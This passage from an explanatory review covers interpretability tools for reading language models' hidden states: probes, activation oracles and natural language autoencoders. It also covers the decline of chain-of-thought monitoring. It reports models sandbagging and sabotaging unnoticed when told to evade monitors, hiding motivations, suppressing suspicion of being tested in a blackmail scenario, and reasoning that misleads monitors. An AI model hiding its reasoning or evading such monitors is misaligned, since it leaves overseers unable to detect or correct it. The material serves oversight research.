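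Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. When they cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of decisions changed. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the usual format. But fewer decisions changed when the first half of the real reasoning was kept than when filler replaced it, so the content had some influence.

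The original model with reasoning missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the version trained to decide immediately missed 8%. An operator who picks the more accurate version gets no reasoning to read, so a probe may be one of the few ways to inspect the decision.

### Why these studies disagree

The difficulty of the task explains part of the difference. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reached answers early on recall questions and gradually on harder problems. The gradual pattern on GPQA-Diamond doesn't seem to result from their probe having been trained only on MMLU. Training it further on about 20 of the harder questions made almost no difference, and forced answering, which requires no training, showed the same pattern. Deciding whether to interrupt a conversation requires weighing several considerations, while deciding whether a tool fits a request is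 often a matter of matching the two.

The controls probably explain another part. Without the text-only baseline, Mendi and Bent's 0.664 would have looked like evidence of an early decision. The tool-call scores are much higher, but nobody has tested how closely a good reader could match them from the prompt alone. Until someone does, the evidence that models decide on tool calls before reasoning is weaker than the scores suggest.

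A decision could have formed earlier in Qwen3-8B's reasoning than Mendi and Bent's probes detected. Most of their probe tests used three-line excerpts, and on complete conversations they did find a modest early signal beyond the text. Their probes also read one token at a time, which may miss information spread over several. On DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe on single tokens reached only 32% accuracy, while the attention probe reached 88%.

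Together, the results suggest that reasoning often adds little when a model can recall the answer, and contributes more when the model has to work it out. They don't support a general claim that models decide first and reason afterwards.

### How far developers rely on written reasoning

Developers check a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misbehavior, usually by having another language model read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was still reassuring, because a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

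OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

*AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, in Financial Express, gives figures from Astra's system card. When researchers told Astra to change how it wrote its reasoning, it complied 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. Two earlier models did so much less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

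These results don't mean that Astra usually hides its intentions. OpenAI notes that they come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It still monitors chains of thought when it uses such models internally, but concludes that it also needs auditing methods that go beyond this. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations.

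Monitorability may continue to decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures of it: how well models perform without written reasoning, and how well they can control that reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes improve performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over it. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own tests.

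Depending on its architecture, a model can replace written reasoning steps with internal ones. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until none of a model's reasoning was legible. Hidden states would then be one of the few records of how the model reached its answer.

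Giving the monitor more text doesn't always help either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records is unknown, and nobody has explained the result. The reasoning may have made the actions look justified, as in the volume example. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

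### When to combine them, and what a disagreement shows

Using both a probe and a text monitor helps most if they miss different violations. Suppose the text monitor misses 20% of violations, the probe misses 40%, and the system raises an alarm when either one does. If their misses are independent, the system will miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4). But if the probe misses every violation that the text monitor misses, the system will still miss 20%. In both cases the system also raises the false alarms of both detectors, so an operator has to test them on the same examples before deciding whether the second is worth having.

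A probe is most likely to add information when the text is missing, very short or under the model's control. Even a tool call without any written reasoning has hidden states. But the experiments on DeepSeek-R1, tool calls and group conversations didn't involve models trying to avoid detection, so they don't show that a probe would have caught the attacks that Astra's monitors missed. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising models during training if a probe can read their decision before they reason. This might make the reasoning influence the decision more, but it might also teach models to store the decision where the probe can't find it.

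For low-stakes uses such as saving tokens, a well-tested probe may be enough by itself. Before an action that is hard to reverse, it makes more sense to check the probe's output, the model's reasoning and the proposed action, and to pause if they conflict.

An operator can interpret a conflict between the probe and the text by checking what the model does next. Suppose the probe gives option B a probability of 95% while the text is still comparing all four options. The model may have settled on B without stating it, or the probe may be predicting B from the question alone. The operator can restart the reasoning from that point several times. If nearly every continuation ends in B, the remaining text rarely changes the answer, but if the answers vary, the probe's 95% was too high.

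Suppose the text supports C but the probe predicts B. If the model answers C, the probe was wrong, although it may have detected an earlier leaning towards B. If the model answers B, the text led readers to expect a different answer, and they shouldn't accept it as an explanation of the model's choice. The probe's correct prediction still doesn't show why the model chose B.

Agreement between a probe and the model's stated reason can also mislead, because hidden states at the end of the reasoning contain information about the text the model has just written. Mendi and Bent looked at 89 cases in which the reason Qwen3-8B gave for speaking or staying silent differed from the kind of contribution the conversation needed. Before the reasoning, a probe matched the stated reason in 26% of cases and the needed contribution in 35%; after it, the figures were 40% and 20%. The categories were hard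 to apply, and two human annotators agreed on only 38% of a sample, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Still, the later probe may have been detecting the explanation the model had just written. An operator who wants an independent check on a stated reason should therefore read the hidden states before the model writes it.

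## Can a hidden state be translated into a trustworthy sentence?

A probe returns a label or a number, but someone who asks why a model ended a couplet with "rabbit" wants a sentence, such as "the model had settled on 'rabbit' by the end of the first line". Researchers have built several kinds of verbaliser that write such sentences. Because verbalisers are language models, their sentences can be plausible without being faithful to the hidden state.

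### Decoding the next paragraph

One way to put a hidden state into words is to turn it into the text that is about to come. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They saved the hidden states at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the second paragraph from them in two ways:

- **Continuation ParaScope** needs no training. The researchers give a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replace the hidden states there with the saved ones, and let the copy write.
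- **Autoencoder ParaScope** uses SONAR, an existing system that compresses a text into 1,024 numbers and turns such numbers back into text. The researchers train a linear map from the hidden states to the numbers SONAR would give for the coming paragraph, and SONAR's decoder then writes the text.

Each decoded paragraph received a score for its cosine similarity to the real one, which is 1 when the numerical summaries of the two texts point in the same direction. The continuation method scored 0.43 and the autoencoder method 0.55. A copy of the model that saw only a paragraph break scored 0.20, and one that also saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50.

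The decoders recovered the subject much better than the details. The autoencoder method produced a paragraph in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time. The continuation method got the same or a related field 43% of the time and matched in moderate detail 15% of the time. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

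The model scored 0.82 when it rewrote the paragraph from all the preceding text, so anyone who has that text can get a better forecast by running the model again. The prompts also listed the topics to cover, which made the subject easy to guess.

In a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, text decoded before the paragraph break had little to do with the next topic (a similarity of 0.12). The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model mostly attends to the paragraph it is writing. But a copy that starts from a state in the middle of a paragraph will naturally continue that paragraph, so this method could miss a plan the model had already stored. They also leave open whether the model uses the information they decoded.

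A ParaScope produces a possible continuation, not an explanation. A decoded paragraph about Mayan architecture suggests what the model will write about next, but a reader still has to work out what that implies about the model.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, they add the hidden state v to the placeholder's own state h, scaled to the same length:

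h(new) = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer in words. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the studied model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to produce the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the hidden states.

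They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one set, each model gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on states from the original model, which had no secret. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool. In another set, the models followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other tool.

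The oracle is right only 21% of the time, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues say they didn't train it to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem by asking each question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The method also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

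### Describing a hidden state so that another model can rebuild it

A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may say yes because the question mentions it. A natural language autoencoder takes no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one hidden state h and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

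L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average hidden state, h̄:

share of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the share would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would need to know to continue a text. This step alone gives a share of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that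 lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the system scoring its answers supposedly favored this. AI auditors that could read the descriptions found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time.

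The method takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so they usually describe a sample.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The reconstruction error applies to the whole description. Suppose a description makes three claims: the text is a comic verse, it is about a rabbit, and it mentions a white jacket. If the first two are enough to rebuild the hidden state, the reconstructor can learn to ignore the third, and the verbaliser is not penalised if that claim is false.

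A false claim can even improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where the verbaliser, given a text about Korean historical records, named a source the text didn't mention, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. If the verbaliser often names this source for texts of this kind, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the topic.

Their experiments fit this account. Deleting true claims from descriptions usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, however, deleting those related to the topic hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The effects were too noisy to show whether a particular sentence was true.

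The objective can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this mathematically. If the hidden states and the rebuilt states must all have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can reach for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the hidden states that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally common states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so without a description the best possible error is 2. The description "the state is horizontal" correctly rules out half of them. But the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2, and the verbaliser gains nothing by being informative.

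A description can therefore identify a hidden state without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested identification and accuracy separately. A monitor model chose the right description over descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the right description with one, two or four claims made false, it chose the right one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out a state, not whether it describes the state correctly.

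False claims are also common in practice. Lek and colleagues examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The text that the hidden state came from contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. In one case, the text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Even so, another model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

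These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, so a correct claim about what the model predicted would come next could count as unsupported.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude models, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models. Lek and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the description must help recover the hidden state from a noisy copy. This objective limited the rise in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't check the claims against anything.

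In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use a language model near the end of training to check the descriptions' claims about the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made those claims much more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward can't cover claims about the explained model's reasoning, because no one has the right answers to check them against.

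For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their general themes. They also trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because they found that recurring claims about the text were more often true. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score to judge whether descriptions are faithful.

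### A planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and included possible endings with "rabbit" or "habit". The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the description captured something the model uses, they edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

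Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of Δ to the hidden state at the line break. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme at all. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

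The edited description also contains the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, another experiment asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit contained no number, so the description seems to have captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

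### An unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. But a description of its hidden states included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

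Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by describing the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each response and counting the response as suspicious if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% in real conversations.

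The comparison with real conversations is essential because a rule that flags a response when just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test can easily produce false alarms. If one description in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, independently of the others, the rule would flag 22% of responses (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are much rarer, at least for ordinary text.

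The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it in the opposite direction. It never rose when they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

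These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure found less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the sampled tokens fell near the passage where it did so. Suspicion is also hard to separate from recognition of a test's format. SWE-bench problems have a distinctive format, which a model that read only the transcript might recognise too. The researchers accept that asking the model afterwards might work as well, though a model could lie to hide its suspicion.

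The descriptions were most convincing when they led to something that people could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

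In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of individual features found the same early calculation.

### Answers that don't need the hidden state

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection to verbalisers. A verbaliser is meant to describe what is inside another model, but its output may instead reflect what was in the prompt or knowledge from the verbaliser's own training. For example, if the model's prompt mentions the United States and the verbaliser names the dollar as the currency, the answer need not have come from the model's hidden states.

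They tested this with questions that earlier studies had used to show that verbalisers work, about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared two verbalisers, LIT and Patchscopes, with the same language model given only the original text. LIT uses the training method that activation oracles build on, while Patchscopes inserts a single hidden state into an untrained copy of the model. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of question.

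| Method | Hidden states it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All tokens at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One token at one layer | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | None | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbaliser beat the model that saw only the text, although LIT did better on some questions. For Llama, LIT identified an athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the text-only model, but a dish's country of origin only 45% of the time, compared with 58%. Equal scores mean this test can't show that LIT used the hidden states, but they don't prove that it ignored them.

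Li and colleagues then invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained a model on their biographies. The model learned these facts, but the verbalisers, which hadn't been trained on the biographies, got every question about them wrong.

In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but LIT named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time and the "correct" country 12% of the time. It must have taken these answers from its own knowledge, and a reader would have had no way to tell.

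Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on activation oracles and got better results. Their oracles hadn't learned the invented facts either, but they answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained verbaliser got about 5% on the open models. Some of the answers therefore probably came from the hidden states, but an auditor could hardly rely on a method that is wrong this often.

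### Text inversion

A verbaliser that does use the hidden state may use it only to work out roughly what the prompt said, then answer as any reader of the prompt would. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. Li and colleagues showed that it is feasible. They trained a model to rebuild the text from Llama's hidden states, then gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as LIT.

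The secret-word and invented-person tests avoid text inversion because the answer isn't in the text. But they depend on specially trained models, and most questions about ordinary models can be answered at least partly from the prompt.

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce the problem for ordinary models by changing what oracles train on. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the hidden states of the first part. On their own tests, where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.435.

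One of these tests gives the oracle hidden states from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. This rules out the simplest kind of text inversion, in which the oracle recovers only those words, but an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier context too.

A stronger test would be to train a text-only model on the same questions. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in the project, and the model performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider one early run strong evidence. They say that if the result held up, oracles would be no more useful than a text-only model for monitoring, but could still show whether a particular hidden state contains some piece of information.

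Bazzani and Mossing come closer to an answer for autoencoders. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the text or the autoencoder's descriptions of 4 to 8 hidden states that Qwen had produced while reading it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The autoencoder had therefore described something that Qwen couldn't report from the text itself.

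However, Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately than Qwen by reading the text alone, so the information was still in the text. An auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions. But auditors have no stronger model to use when the model under study is the strongest available, which is when they would most want a verbaliser.

So far, descriptions have added less to explanations of behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing led Qwen to expect that a black square marked the right answer, then put the square next to a wrong one. To determine whether the square had caused a mistake, they removed it and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. They tested whether a description could also show that the square was the cause, and none of their improvements to the autoencoder clearly helped. They also cite a study in which several such methods, including autoencoders, were no better than reading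 the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

### Four checks on one sentence

There are four ways to check the sentence "At the line break, Opus 4.6 plans to end the couplet with 'rabbit'", which summarises the description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained.

1. **Does it need the hidden state?** Probably not. A reader who sees "carrot" and "grab it" might well guess "rabbit". This doesn't make the sentence false, but it means that the verbaliser could have written it without learning anything about the model's plan. A line ending in "fright" would be a better test, because "night", "light" and "sight" would all fit. If descriptions named the model's eventual word in 60% of such couplets and a text-only model did so in 30%, the hidden states would be adding something.
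2. **Does it predict new outputs?** It passes on the published example, where the model's second line did end in "rabbit". A proper test would sample perhaps 100 new completions, and would also cover other couplets. The predictions would have to beat those of the text-only model from the first check.
3. **Does editing the state it names change the output?** It partly passes, since steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" at the line break worked about half the time. But the researchers changed every word related to the rabbit, so the result supports the theme of the description more than this exact sentence.
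4. **Do independent methods agree?** For Claude 3.5 Haiku they do, because Lindsey and colleagues had found features for "rabbit" at the same line break without using a verbaliser. That is only indirect support for a claim about Opus 4.6, which is a different model. Tracing the features of Opus 4.6 on the same couplet would settle this.

The sentence can therefore say only that the hidden state at the line break carried information about a rhyme with "rabbit", and that changing this state often changed the rhyme. "Plans to" would be too strong, because the model might have reached the same rhyme from the first line without that information.

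Other sentences in the same description do worse. One quotes the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt, so a reader can reject it without any of the four checks. Another suggests that the verse will end with a joke about an actor in a rabbit suit. A reader can't rule that out from the prompt, but the only evidence for it is that the verbaliser wrote it.
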